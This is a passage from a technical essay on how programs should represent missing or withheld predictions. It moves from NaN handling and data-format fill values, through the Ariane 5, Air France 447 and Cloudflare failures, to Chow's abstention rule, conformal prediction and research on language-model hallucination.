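A killed NaN can also affect which parts of a program run. Allred and colleagues deliberately inserted NaNs into a widely used Julia library for solving differential equations. The library detected a NaN and printed a message that it would exit, but then ran forever. An outer loop was meant to run until a list of times was empty, and an inner loop removed times from the list only while a certain product was less than the next time. With a NaN in the product, that comparison was always false, so the list never shrank. The harm was small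 because the program was already supposed to exit, but a user who left it running overnight would have found neither an answer nor a crash.

### Formats with little or no room for NaN

Machine-learning engineers often store a model's numbers in 16, 8 or even 4 bits to save memory and time. The usual 16-bit formats include both infinity and NaN. An 8-bit format has only 256 patterns, so each one reserved for a special value leaves one fewer for ordinary numbers. One common 8-bit format, E4M3, therefore omits infinity and has only one NaN pattern for each sign, which raises its largest number from 240 to 448. Another, E5M2, includes both infinity and NaN and has a largest number of 57,344, but its values are further apart.

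The E4M3 format has no infinity, so converting a number that is too large for it either returns NaN or caps the number at 448, depending on a setting. Capping usually helps because it can keep one large number from spoiling a whole calculation. But it can also make the result of a badly wrong calculation look ordinary.

The 4-bit format E2M1 cannot represent NaN, because all 16 of its bit patterns stand for ordinary numbers from −6 to 6. In one standard scheme, blocks of 32 such numbers share a scaling factor that can be NaN, but a NaN there marks all 32 as undefined. Eight-bit integers have no NaN either. An engineer converting a model to one of these formats should check for NaN first, since it may be undetectable afterwards.

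Weather and climate file formats have explicit rules for marking gaps in data. In netCDF, a standard format for gridded data, each variable can declare a fill value that stands for "no data". A program can read this value from the file, without a manual, and hide the missing points automatically.

A missing value can look like a real one if a program converts the data before checking for the fill value. To save space, files often store temperatures as 16-bit integers, which a program converts to degrees by multiplying by a scale and adding an offset. Suppose the fill value is −32,768, the scale is 0.002 and the offset is 20. A program that converts first gets −32,768 × 0.002 + 20, or about −45.5 °C, which is a real winter temperature in Siberia, and a later check for −32,768 won't find it.

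GRIB, a format that weather services use to exchange forecasts, can include a map with one bit for each grid point showing whether that point has a value, so no temperature has to be reserved to mean "missing". But a single bit cannot give the reason for a gap. A map of sea temperatures has no value in the Sahara because there is no sea there, and no value under a storm because cloud blocked the satellite's view. A better sensor would fill only the gap under the storm. The conventions that climate scientists use with netCDF allow a second variable whose status codes can record the reason.

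### Ariane 5: a failure report read as data

Ariane 5 used several of these representations within a fraction of a second. Its inertial reference unit tried to convert a number to a 16-bit integer, a type with a maximum of 32,767 and no NaN. The number was too large, so the conversion raised an exception.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow in this way and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%, and partly because they believed those variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. One of the three depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and the software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed much more slowly than Ariane 5.

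The specification also required the unit, after any exception, to report the failure on the data bus (the shared line between the rocket's computers), save the details in memory and shut its processor down. The unit did so, and the main computer interpreted the failure report as flight data.

The rocket carried a second unit in case the first one broke. It ran the same software and had stopped for the same reason one data cycle (about 72 milliseconds) earlier. The Inquiry Board traced this to a habit of planning only for random hardware faults, which seldom strike two units at once. Capping the oversized number at 32,767 would probably have done no harm, because nothing needed that number during flight. Raising an exception is a good way to keep a program from using a bad value, but here it stopped the whole program even though the other values were good.

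### Air France 447: no valid data read as no danger

Aircraft designers address the Ariane problem by sending a status with every measurement. Under ARINC 429, a standard for data on airliners, each message is a 32-bit word. A diagram from the Aircraft Electronics Association shows 19 bits for the data, eight for a label that identifies the quantity, and a small field for its sign or status. For ordinary binary numbers, the status can be normal operation, functional test, failure warning or no computed data. "Failure warning" means the source has broken down. "No computed data" means the source is working but cannot calculate a reliable value, which is close to an abstention.

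The code for a failure warning is 00, which is a sensible default because equipment that leaves the status bits blank then reports a failure instead of a healthy reading. The standard's decimal format lacks this protection because 00 means a plus sign there.

Status flags don't help if the receiving program draws the wrong conclusion from them. Air France flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the French air accident investigators, BEA, describes how ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the crew's control inputs put the aircraft into a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

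The stall warning sounded when the highest valid reading of the angle of attack passed a threshold. The sensors need enough airflow to work, so the system treated all three readings as invalid whenever all three measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. The angle of attack then became what the aviation news service FlightGlobal called "non-computed data", and the alarm shut off.

The alarm used the same logic as "alert if risk is greater than 0.8". It sounded only if at least one valid reading exceeded the threshold. With no valid readings, the condition was false and the alarm stayed silent, as it would in normal flight, even though the aircraft was in a deep stall. The BEA found that every valid angle of attack during the rest of the flight was at least 35°.

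The pilots therefore got misleading feedback. When the pilot at the controls correctly lowered the nose, the angle readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice he then raised the nose, and the warning stopped. BEA counted ten restarts after the captain returned to the cockpit, and thought the repeated switching may have made the situation much harder for him to understand.

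The warning's silence was a serious design flaw, but it didn't cause the stall. It probably made little difference to the outcome either, because the BEA thought it was already too late to recover by then. The warning had also sounded continuously for 54 seconds earlier, as a source at the manufacturer told FlightGlobal, and the crew had not responded correctly.

The stall warning had a separate problem about a minute earlier. Its threshold depends on the aircraft's speed, and the blocked probes gave speeds that were far too low. The system treated these speeds as valid, so the threshold jumped to about 10°, which BEA concluded probably cut the first warnings short. The warning later stopped because the system had no readings that it treated as valid.

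Switching to the "unless" form would not have solved the problem, because aircraft taxi at less than 60 knots and the alarm would sound on every trip to the runway. The designers had chosen the 60-knot rule to prevent spurious warnings. With a third output, such as a light for "stall warning unavailable", pilots could at least have known that silence did not mean the aircraft was safe. BEA recommended a review of how the warning works at very low measured speeds.

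### Cloudflare: a crash and a misleading zero

On 18 November 2025, a single fault caused two kinds of missing prediction on the network of Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites. One of Cloudflare's programs predicts whether each request comes from a person or from automated software (a "bot"), and website owners can use the score to block visitors.

Cloudflare (2025) explained on the day of the outage that a change to database permissions had caused a query to return duplicate rows. The query supplied the list of features, the characteristics of a request that the model uses for its prediction. The list normally had about 60 entries, but the duplicates brought it to more than 200, and the bot program had memory for only 200.

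Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its traffic-handling software to a new one written in Rust. The new version received a result that could hold either a value or an error. Rust programmers must acknowledge both possibilities, but they can use a shortcut called "unwrap", which takes the value if there is one and otherwise stops the program. The code used unwrap on a result that held an error, so the program stopped and visitors saw an error page instead of the website.

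The old version kept running and gave every request a bot score of zero. Cloudflare's documentation page *Bot scores* defines a scale from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly human). Zero is a sentinel for "not computed", and already had that meaning by April 2025 in Cloudflare's *Bot signals*, which describes scores from 2 to 29 as "likely automated".

A website owner who wants to block bots might write "block if the score is below 30". This rule works for every real score, but it also blocks zero, the sentinel for a missing score. Cloudflare explained that customers whose rules blocked bots would therefore have seen large numbers of false positives. Cloudflare also warns in its documentation that a request with a score of zero is not necessarily safe or human. During the outage, however, the danger was that people would be treated as bots, because zero is next to the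 most suspicious score. A sentinel of −1 would have caused the same problem.

Which version was better depended on the customer. The old version was clearly better for websites that did not use bot scores, because their visitors noticed nothing. But on websites that blocked visitors with low scores, it turned real people away for a false reason, and the owner could not tell from the score that anything was wrong. During the incident, Cloudflare's engineers moved two of the company's own services back to the old version because it did less damage there.

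The crash began to disrupt customer traffic at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later, but the engineers were not confident that the feature list was responsible until 13:37. At first they suspected an attack, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again as good and bad versions of the list alternated. The error page did not show what had failed. The engineers eventually fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version of the list. The software could perhaps have done this itself if its designers had kept the last good list as a fallback.

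### What a prediction record should contain

These cases suggest that a program should send a record instead of a bare number. The record needs at least five fields: value, status, reason, time and fallback used. The table shows records for three patients in the hospital example.

| Field | Patient A | Patient B | Patient C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.34 | None | 0.22 |
| Status | Predicted | Abstained | Predicted |
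| Reason | None needed | Blood pressure missing | Main model ran out of time |
| Time | Made 14:00, expires 15:00 | Made 14:00, expires 15:00 | Made 14:01, expires 15:00 |
| Fallback used | None | Nurse to examine patient | Simpler model |

The value should be empty when there is no prediction. If patient B's record contained a 0 instead, some program would eventually treat it as a low risk.

The status should come from a short fixed list, such as "predicted", "abstained", "failed" and "refused", so that other programs can act on it. The reason can be more detailed, because people will use it to find the cause. If the bot program's errors had included the reason "feature list exceeds 200 entries", Cloudflare's engineers might have saved much of the two hours.

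The time field protects against old predictions. If the program crashes, a screen may continue to show its last prediction, such as 0.34, after it is out of date. An expiry time allows the screen to remove it. The time field also helps detect crashes, since a program that has crashed completely cannot send a record with the status "failed". If records are due every hour and none arrives, the alarm program can report the failure.

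Patient C's record shows why the fallback needs its own field. The patient has a usable estimate, so the status is "predicted", but the main model did not produce it. Without the last field, the estimate would be counted as the main model's, overstating its coverage. Anyone who later scores the program's forecasts will need the same information to separate missing predictions from invalid ones.

### What if callers ignore the status?

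One objection to adding four more fields to a record is that busy programmers will read the value and ignore the rest. This is largely right. Ariane's main computer acted on a failure report, and a website owner who checks whether a bot score is below 30 has probably not thought about what a score of zero means.

But if the record omits the value whenever the status is not "predicted", a program that ignores the status has no plausible number to use. In Python, it will stop with an error at the first comparison. In JavaScript, it may still treat the missing value as zero, so the record should come with a small library whose function returns the value only after checking the status and the expiry time. In a language with option types, that function can return an option, and the compiler will then reject code that doesn't handle the empty case.

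The compiler can't ensure that a programmer handles a missing prediction well. A programmer can write "unwrap", as at Cloudflare, and the program will crash if the value is missing. Worse, a programmer can use "unwrap_or" to substitute a chosen number, and choosing 0 makes a missing prediction look like a low risk. Reviewers can at least find these shortcuts by searching for their names, which they can't do for every place where a programmer forgot about NaN.

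The most direct check is to send missing predictions on purpose and watch what the receiving program does. Allred and colleagues did this with Finch, a tool that turns equations into simulation code. A NaN in the input made Finch crash later, with an error message about list positions that gave no hint of the cause. They also found that a test can pass without testing anything. They found no faults in a package that simulates bodies moving under gravity, then realised that their tool had inserted no NaNs, because all the package's arithmetic took place in another library. A hospital could run the same test in an afternoon by removing one patient's blood pressure, following the record to the screen at the nurses' station, and checking whether it shows "no estimate", a reassuring number or nothing.

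## When a predictor should decline to answer

The spam filter in the earlier examples leaves an email unlabelled unless its confidence reaches 90%. Its designers could have chosen 60% or 99% instead, and the best choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. To work out this relation for machines that read characters, C. K. Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The resulting threshold rule, now called Chow's rule, took its usual form in 1970.

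### Chow's rule

Suppose a machine sorts letters by reading the last digit of a postcode. If it misreads the digit, the letter goes to the wrong town and the post office loses a dollar. If the machine abstains, a clerk reads the digit at a cost of 10 cents. A correct reading by the machine costs nothing.

Let p be the probability that the machine's best guess is right. Guessing has an expected cost of 1 − p dollars, because the post office pays a dollar whenever the guess is wrong. Abstaining costs d = 0.10 dollars whatever the digit is. The machine should therefore guess when

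1 − p < d, which is the same as p > 1 − d.

The threshold here is 90%, where guessing and abstaining both cost 10 cents on average.

The rule also shows when an abstention option is pointless. With two possible labels, the better guess is right at least half the time, so a machine should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error. With ten digits, the best guess might be right only 10% of the time, so abstaining can be worthwhile whenever its penalty is less than 90% of the penalty for an error.

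The machine doesn't need a precise estimate of p. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, if d is 0.2, the decision depends only on whether p is above 0.8.

### Points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Tests often use points instead of costs, and researchers sometimes state the points in the prompt they give a language model. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and an error loses L. The expected score for answering is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero when

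p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold, t. This is Chow's rule in different units. Compared with a correct answer, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + L points, so an abstention loses 1/(1 + L) as much as an error. Putting d = 1/(1 + L) into Chow's threshold of 1 − d gives L/(1 + L). The post office's costs correspond to L = 9.

Suppose the machine reads ten letters with these results:

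| Letter | Stated confidence | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Right |
| 2 | 97% | Right |
| 3 | 95% | Right |
| 4 | 92% | Right |
| 5 | 88% | Right |
| 6 | 80% | Right |
| 7 | 78% | Wrong |
| 8 | 70% | Right |
| 9 | 60% | Wrong |
| 10 | 55% | Right |

The penalty for errors determines how many of the ten it should answer.

| L | Threshold | Coverage | Selective error | Score | Score for answering all ten |
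|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 20% (2 of 10) | 8 − 2 = 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 75% | 70% | 14% (1 of 7) | 6 − 3 = 3 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| 9 | 90% | 40% | 0% (0 of 4) | 4 − 0 = 4 | 8 − 18 = −10 |

The same ten readings that earn 6 points when L is 1 lose 10 points when L is 9.

At L = 3, the machine would have scored 6 instead of 3 if it had skipped letter 7. Answering was still the right decision, because at 78% confidence the expected score was 0.78 − 3 × 0.22 = 0.12. At L = 9, the machine passed letters 5 and 6 to the clerk, although it would have read both correctly. That was also the right decision, because the expected scores for answering were −0.2 and −1.

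### Risk-coverage curves

Designers can compare all possible thresholds at once by ranking the cases from most to least confident and calculating the selective error as coverage grows. For the ten letters, the selective error is 0% up to a coverage of 60%, then 14% at 70%, 12.5% at 80%, 22% at 90% and 20% at 100%. A plot of these figures is called a risk-coverage curve. Hendrickx and colleagues describe an equivalent plot of accuracy against the rejection rate.

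Two more curves are useful for comparison. Abstaining at random would give a selective error of about 20% at every coverage. A machine given the outcomes in advance would abstain on letters 7 and 9 first and make no errors up to a coverage of 80%. Researchers call its curve the oracle curve. The closer a program's curve is to the oracle curve, the better its confidence identifies its mistakes.

The curve doesn't show which point on it to choose. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) compare three ways of choosing. A designer can set a penalty for abstaining and minimise the total loss, set a maximum selective error and answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. They prove that in all three cases the best program answers when the expected loss of its best answer is below some threshold and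 abstains when it is above. At the threshold itself, the program may have to choose at random whether to answer. If the post office required 70% coverage and letters 6 to 9 all had a confidence of 80%, the machine would read letters 1 to 5 and a random two of those four.

Setting a price on each abstention is the natural choice if somebody knows the price. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees*, a paper about predictions in hospitals, recommends using the cost of asking a human expert. But Franc and colleagues note that errors and abstentions may be measured in different units. A wrong diagnosis harms a patient, while an abstention takes ten minutes of a doctor's time, and a hospital may have no agreed way to convert one into the other. It probably knows how many cases its doctors can review. If they have time for 30 in every 100, it can set a minimum coverage of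 70%.

A price and a minimum coverage have different effects when the cases get harder. Suppose 40% of letters normally reach the 90% threshold, but only 20% do in December because people send handwritten cards. If the post office has fixed the price, the threshold stays at 90% and the clerks receive 80 letters in every 100 instead of 60. If it has set a minimum coverage of 40%, the clerks get no extra work, but the machine guesses at digits it would otherwise have passed on, and more cards go to the wrong town. The post office therefore needs to monitor the clerks' workload if it fixes the price, or the errors if it fixes the coverage.

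### What overconfidence does to the rule

Chow's rule needs the real probability that an answer is right, but a program has only its stated confidence. The two agree if the program is calibrated, meaning it is right in 95% of the cases where its stated confidence is 95%, and likewise at every other level. Chow assumed that the relevant statistics were known, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that knowing these probabilities exactly is impossible in practice.

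Suppose a program states 95% confidence on each of 100 cases and gets only 80 right. Since 95% is above the threshold at L = 1, 3 and 9, the program answers all 100 cases at all three values.

| L | Threshold | Score if 95 were right | Actual score with 80 right | Score for abstaining on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95 − 5 = 90 | 80 − 20 = 60 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 95 − 15 = 80 | 80 − 60 = 20 | 0 |
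| 9 | 90% | 95 − 45 = 50 | 80 − 180 = −100 | 0 |

At L = 1 and L = 3, the overconfidence is harmless, because the real figure of 80% is also above the threshold. At L = 9, the program answered every case when it should have abstained on all of them. Overconfidence changes the decision only when the stated confidence is above the threshold and the real figure is below it. This is a bigger danger when errors are serious, because the threshold is then high and a modest exaggeration is enough to clear it. Designers also have the most reason to want an abstention option in these cases.

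Underconfidence also loses points. A program that states 85% confidence but is right 95% of the time would abstain at L = 9, giving up 50 points in every 100 cases.

When a program overstates its confidence, designers can often adjust the threshold instead of changing the program. They test the program on cases with known outcomes and find the stated confidence at which it is right 90% of the time. If that is 99%, they set the threshold at 99%. This works if the program ranks its answers correctly, and Hendrickx and colleagues note that an accurate ranking is often enough to set a threshold. If designers instead require the program to answer a minimum share of cases, such as 70%, only the ranking matters, because overstated confidence doesn't change which cases are in the top 70% if their order stays the same.

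The ranking becomes unreliable when a program is more overconfident about some kinds of case than others. Suppose the sorting machine assigns 95% confidence to many of its 1s and 7s, but 97% of those 1s are correct and only 80% of those 7s are. No single threshold can accept those 1s and reject those 7s. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a set of thresholds related to the classes. The post office could require 90% confidence for a 1 and 99% for a 7, but it would first need enough test cases of each digit to notice the difference in accuracy.

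### When abstaining more makes the answers worse

If the ranking is bad enough, a higher threshold can lower the accuracy of the remaining answers. Raising the threshold from 70% to 75% removes the answers whose confidence lies between those figures, so accuracy improves only if those answers were less accurate than the ones that remain. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if, and only if, no band of confidence is more accurate than the answers above it taken together. Doku calls a band that breaks this condition an inversion zone. The ten letters include a small inversion zone at letter 8. That letter was right and one of the seven above it was wrong, so dropping letter 8 raised the selective error from 12.5% to 14%.

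Doku acknowledges that the theorem is simple. The paper is more useful on what causes inversions in practice. One experiment used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings from one to five stars. A model predicted how users would rate films, and its confidence was the number of earlier ratings available to it. Doku tested it on new users and, separately, on ratings made later than any in the training data. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in stars.

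| Share of predictions withheld | New users | Later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 |

Every extra abstention helped for new users, but for later ratings, abstaining on more than 10% of cases increased the error, and at 15% the error was higher than with no abstention. Doku attributes this to using a count of ratings, which measures how much data the model has but not whether the data are out of date. A user with 300 old ratings seems safe to predict for, even if that user's taste has since changed.

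Doku then adjusted the thresholds to recent data, but this didn't help, because a new threshold cannot fix a ranking that puts the wrong cases at the top. With 15% of predictions withheld, the average error was 1.032, compared with 1.028 for the unadjusted thresholds. A different measure of confidence worked better. Doku trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and withheld the predictions on which they disagreed most, which cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001 with 25% withheld. Measuring how recent the ratings were also helped a little, but combining recency with the old counts gave worse results than never abstaining.

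These effects are small. The rise from 1.027 to 1.035 is less than 1%, and Doku acknowledges that the evidence of failure under changing conditions comes mainly from this one dataset. An inversion can also have a more ordinary cause, such as the hand-tuned confidence score that produced one in online advertising data. The inversion disappeared when Doku fitted a standard statistical model to the same features.

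Designers can easily check whether a program's confidence tracks its accuracy by grouping test cases into bands of confidence and comparing the accuracy of each band. On 10,000 hospital stays, which a program sorted into 12 care pathways, Doku found that accuracy never fell as confidence rose. The program was right 35% of the time when it answered every case, 86% when it answered the most confident 8%, and 98.6% when it answered the most confident 0.9%. Its confidence was therefore a very good guide to its mistakes, but a hospital that needed it to handle half of its patients still couldn't use it.

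### Abstaining from time-series forecasts

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the number of tourists who visit a country each month. Forecasts are rarely exactly right, so the program can't use the probability of being right and has to estimate how large its error will be. One common estimate is the width of the prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value in, for example, 90% of cases, and a wide interval suggests an uncertain forecast.

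Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, compared interval width with their own method. They ran a forecasting model at many past dates in each series and ranked its errors from smallest to largest within that series. They then trained a second model to predict the rank from features of the most recent observations, so it can make its prediction before the forecasting model runs. They trained this second model on one collection of series, adapted it with early data from another collection, and tested it on that collection's later data.

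The table shows one model's average error on the remaining forecasts of monthly tourism data, relative to the size of the numbers being forecast.

| Share of forecasts withheld | Second model | Interval width | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.307 |
| 5% | 0.295 | 0.304 | 0.275 |
| 10% | 0.284 | 0.310 | 0.256 |
| 20% | 0.264 | 0.322 | 0.226 |
| 40% | 0.226 | 0.343 | 0.182 |

With 5% of forecasts withheld, the second model removed about 38% of the error that perfect foresight could have removed, and with 40% withheld it removed about 65%. Withholding the forecasts with the widest intervals was worse than withholding none, except when only 5% were withheld. For another forecasting model on the same data, interval width and error had a rank correlation of −0.27, so forecasts with wider intervals tended to be more accurate.

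A much simpler signal also did well. Withholding the 40% of forecasts where the size of recent errors had varied most brought the average down to 0.249. On a small collection of quarterly series, with the same forecasting model, this signal beat the second model when only 5% or 10% of forecasts were withheld. Inácio and colleagues point out that all the methods they compared against relied on recent errors, so the study doesn't show how theirs would fare against other kinds of method.

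The method's main limitation for a designer is that it ranks each forecast only against others in the same series. A forecast in the worst tenth may be excellent if the series is very steady, and one in the best tenth may be useless if the series is erratic. A designer can use the ranks to decide which forecasts to drop to reach a chosen coverage, but can't weigh them against the penalty for abstaining, as Chow's rule requires.

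### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, with a guarantee that holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a four-step recipe. Suppose the sorting machine has to tell 1s from 7s.

1. Choose a score for how badly a label fits a case. Here it is the number of pixels by which the scanned digit differs from the most similar training example with that label.
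2. Take some labelled cases that played no part in training, and calculate the score of each one's true label. Suppose nine digits have scores of 4, 5, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13, 16 and 30.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α, and find the cut-off. With n calibration cases, it is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With α = 20%, that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 16.
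4. For each new digit, try every label and keep those with a score no higher than the cut-off.

| New digit | Score for "1" | Score for "7" | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 1 | 6 | 41 | {1} |
| A 1 with a long stroke at the top | 12 | 14 | {1, 7} |
| A coffee stain | 58 | 63 | Empty |

The set is guaranteed to contain the right label at least 80% of the time. Researchers call this rate "coverage", but that word already means the share of cases a program answers, so *containment rate* is clearer here.

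If the new digit comes from the same source as the nine calibration digits, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten scores are put in order. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight, and so no higher than the cut-off. This guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the model, although a useless score produces useless sets.

*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a program that answers only when the set contains exactly one label. It treats an empty set, where no label fits, as a novelty rejection, and a full set, where the program can't exclude either label, as an ambiguity rejection. The difference is useful to the clerk because the rest of the address may settle whether an ambiguous digit is a 1 or a 7, while a novelty rejection may mean that the mark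 is something other than a digit, such as a coffee stain.

However, an empty set indicates an unfamiliar case only if the score measures unfamiliarity. A common score is one minus the model's probability for the label. If the cut-off is 0.3, the program keeps labels with a probability of at least 70%. A digit that is 55% likely to be a 1 and 45% likely to be a 7 gets an empty set, although it is ambiguous rather than unfamiliar. If the model gives the coffee stain a 97% probability of being a 7, the stain gets the set {7}. With this score and only two labels, one cut-off can't produce both empty and full sets, so the program can't distinguish the two kinds of rejection.

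The guarantee also applies to the sets as a whole and not to the single answers. A full set always contains the right label and an empty set never does, so every other miss must fall on a set with one label. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive from this that

selective error = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

Suppose α is 10%, there are no empty sets, and 40% of the sets have one label. The selective error is 0.10/0.40 = 25%. A user who took "90% guaranteed" to be the accuracy of the answers would see 2.5 times as many errors as expected. The formula is exact when the program is given the true label after each case. With a fixed calibration set, the formula needs a correction, which matters most when the calibration set is small. The researchers also found that some coverages cannot be achieved. On one dataset, no choice of α gave one-label sets for more than about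 40% of cases, so the program had to abstain on at least 60%.

The containment rate is an average, so it can be high even when the program nearly always fails on one group. If 80% of postcodes are printed and 20% are handwritten, the sets could reach 80% by containing the right digit for every printed postcode and for none of the handwritten ones. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that sets built from the probability-based score tend to miss the right label too often in hard groups and too rarely in easy ones. A designer who knows the groups can calibrate the program separately for each.

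The guarantee requires that the calibration cases and the new case be equally likely to have arrived in any order, an essential premise that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call exchangeability in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. A new scanner that thickens every stroke would violate this premise. The true labels would have higher scores than before, and more than 20% of them would exceed the cut-off of 16. With the pixel score, the post office would probably notice a rise in empty sets and could recalibrate, but with the probability score, the machine might go on confidently returning single, wrong digits.

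### When the costs vary

Chow's rule in its simplest form also assumes that every abstention costs the same. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version in which each case x has its own abstention cost c(x), and the program answers when the probability of its best label exceeds 1 − c(x). If no clerk works at night and a delay until morning costs 40 cents, the night threshold is 60%. A machine that is 80% confident in a digit should then read it at midnight, even though it should send the same digit to the clerk at noon.

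The cost of an abstention is harder to measure, because the fallback can be wrong too. If the clerk misreads 5% of the letters, an abstention costs 10 cents for the clerk's time and an average of 5 cents for errors, which lowers the threshold to 85%. But digits that are hard for the machine are often hard for people too. If the clerk misreads 30% of the letters that the machine passes on, an abstention costs 40 cents and the threshold is only 60%. The post office therefore needs to measure the clerk's accuracy on those letters, not on all mail. The cost also rises if many letters reach the clerk at once.

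Some errors are also worse than others. Suppose a program labels moles as benign or cancerous. Calling a cancer benign has a loss of 1. Calling a benign mole cancerous has a loss of 0.1 because the patient has an unnecessary biopsy, and abstaining has a loss of 0.05 because a dermatologist has to look at the mole. Let p now be the probability of cancer.

- "Benign" has an expected cost of p, which is below 0.05 when p is below 5%.
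- "Cancerous" has an expected cost of 0.1 × (1 − p), which is below 0.05 when p is above 50%.

So the program should abstain when the probability of cancer is between 5% and 50%. It needs 95% confidence to call a mole benign but only a little over 50% to call it cancerous. A single threshold of 90% would be wrong for both labels, because the program would call a mole benign when the chance of cancer is 8% and withhold a warning when the chance is 60%.

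## Whether language models say when they do not know

The postcode machine's designers could easily make it abstain because it produced a confidence figure with every reading, and they only had to choose a threshold. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives its user only text. It can reply to any question, including one it has no basis for answering.

### Why there is always a next word

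A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. The probabilities always add up to one, so there is always a next token. A question about an obscure person therefore doesn't produce an undefined result like the 0/0 that naive Bayes gave for the yellow square. The model can write "I don't know", but only if it picks those tokens over the tokens of a plausible-looking answer.

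In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for more context. The initials match those of the Production Guild of Great Britain. Researchers call such confident falsehoods hallucinations.

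Developers can get a language model to abstain in two ways. They can train it until "I don't know" becomes the most likely reply when its answer would probably be wrong, or they can let it answer every question and add a separate check that withholds doubtful answers.

### Facts that appear once

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that removing every falsehood from that text and adding plenty of examples of "I don't know" isn't enough to prevent hallucinations.

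Suppose the training text answers ten questions about birthdays: five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie, one about a village mayor and one about a retired dentist. Two of the ten answers, or 20%, are about someone who appears only once. Alan Turing found that this share estimates the chance that the next question will be about someone who has not appeared at all. If many people in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many others.

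The model has no information about which of 365 dates is right for those missing people, but it has learned that a date usually follows a question about a birthday. If it gives dates as often as its training text does, it will name one at random and be wrong 364 times out of 365, so its overall error rate will be about 20%.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Let s be the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, N the number of examples, and m the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. If the facts follow no pattern, then with a probability of at least 99%,

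error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how far the model departs from its training text in one respect, explained below. With 100 million examples, s = 20% and δ = 0, the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time. With a million examples, the sample-size term grows to 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum error rate falls to about 8%.

The bound is nearly as high as it could be. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a model that memorises every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it abstains at the same rate as the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is at most s, apart from a small correction for sample size.

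Kalai and colleagues call a model calibrated when its δ is small. To calculate δ, they take all the replies to which the model gives more than a certain probability, and measure the difference between how often those replies occur in the training text and in the model's own output. A model can be calibrated in this sense even if its stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. Pretraining reduces δ. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its δ would be large because its training text usually gives answers. Hallucination is therefore avoidable under the theorem, but only if the model stops imitating its training text, which later stages of training can make it do.

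A more general theorem in the same paper covers other causes of error. It treats the model as a classifier that judges whether a statement is valid, and shows that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging. No classifier can do better than a coin toss on a birthday that never appeared in training, so the minimum error rate when writing is about 100%, which agrees with being wrong 364 times out of 365.

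The number of facts that appear only once in training text explains some errors better than others. Capital cities appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, and language models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

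Later training can teach a model to abstain, but models still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. The penalty for errors, L, is then zero, and so is the correctness threshold. A guess with a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

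"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of ten influential tests gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave little. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors.

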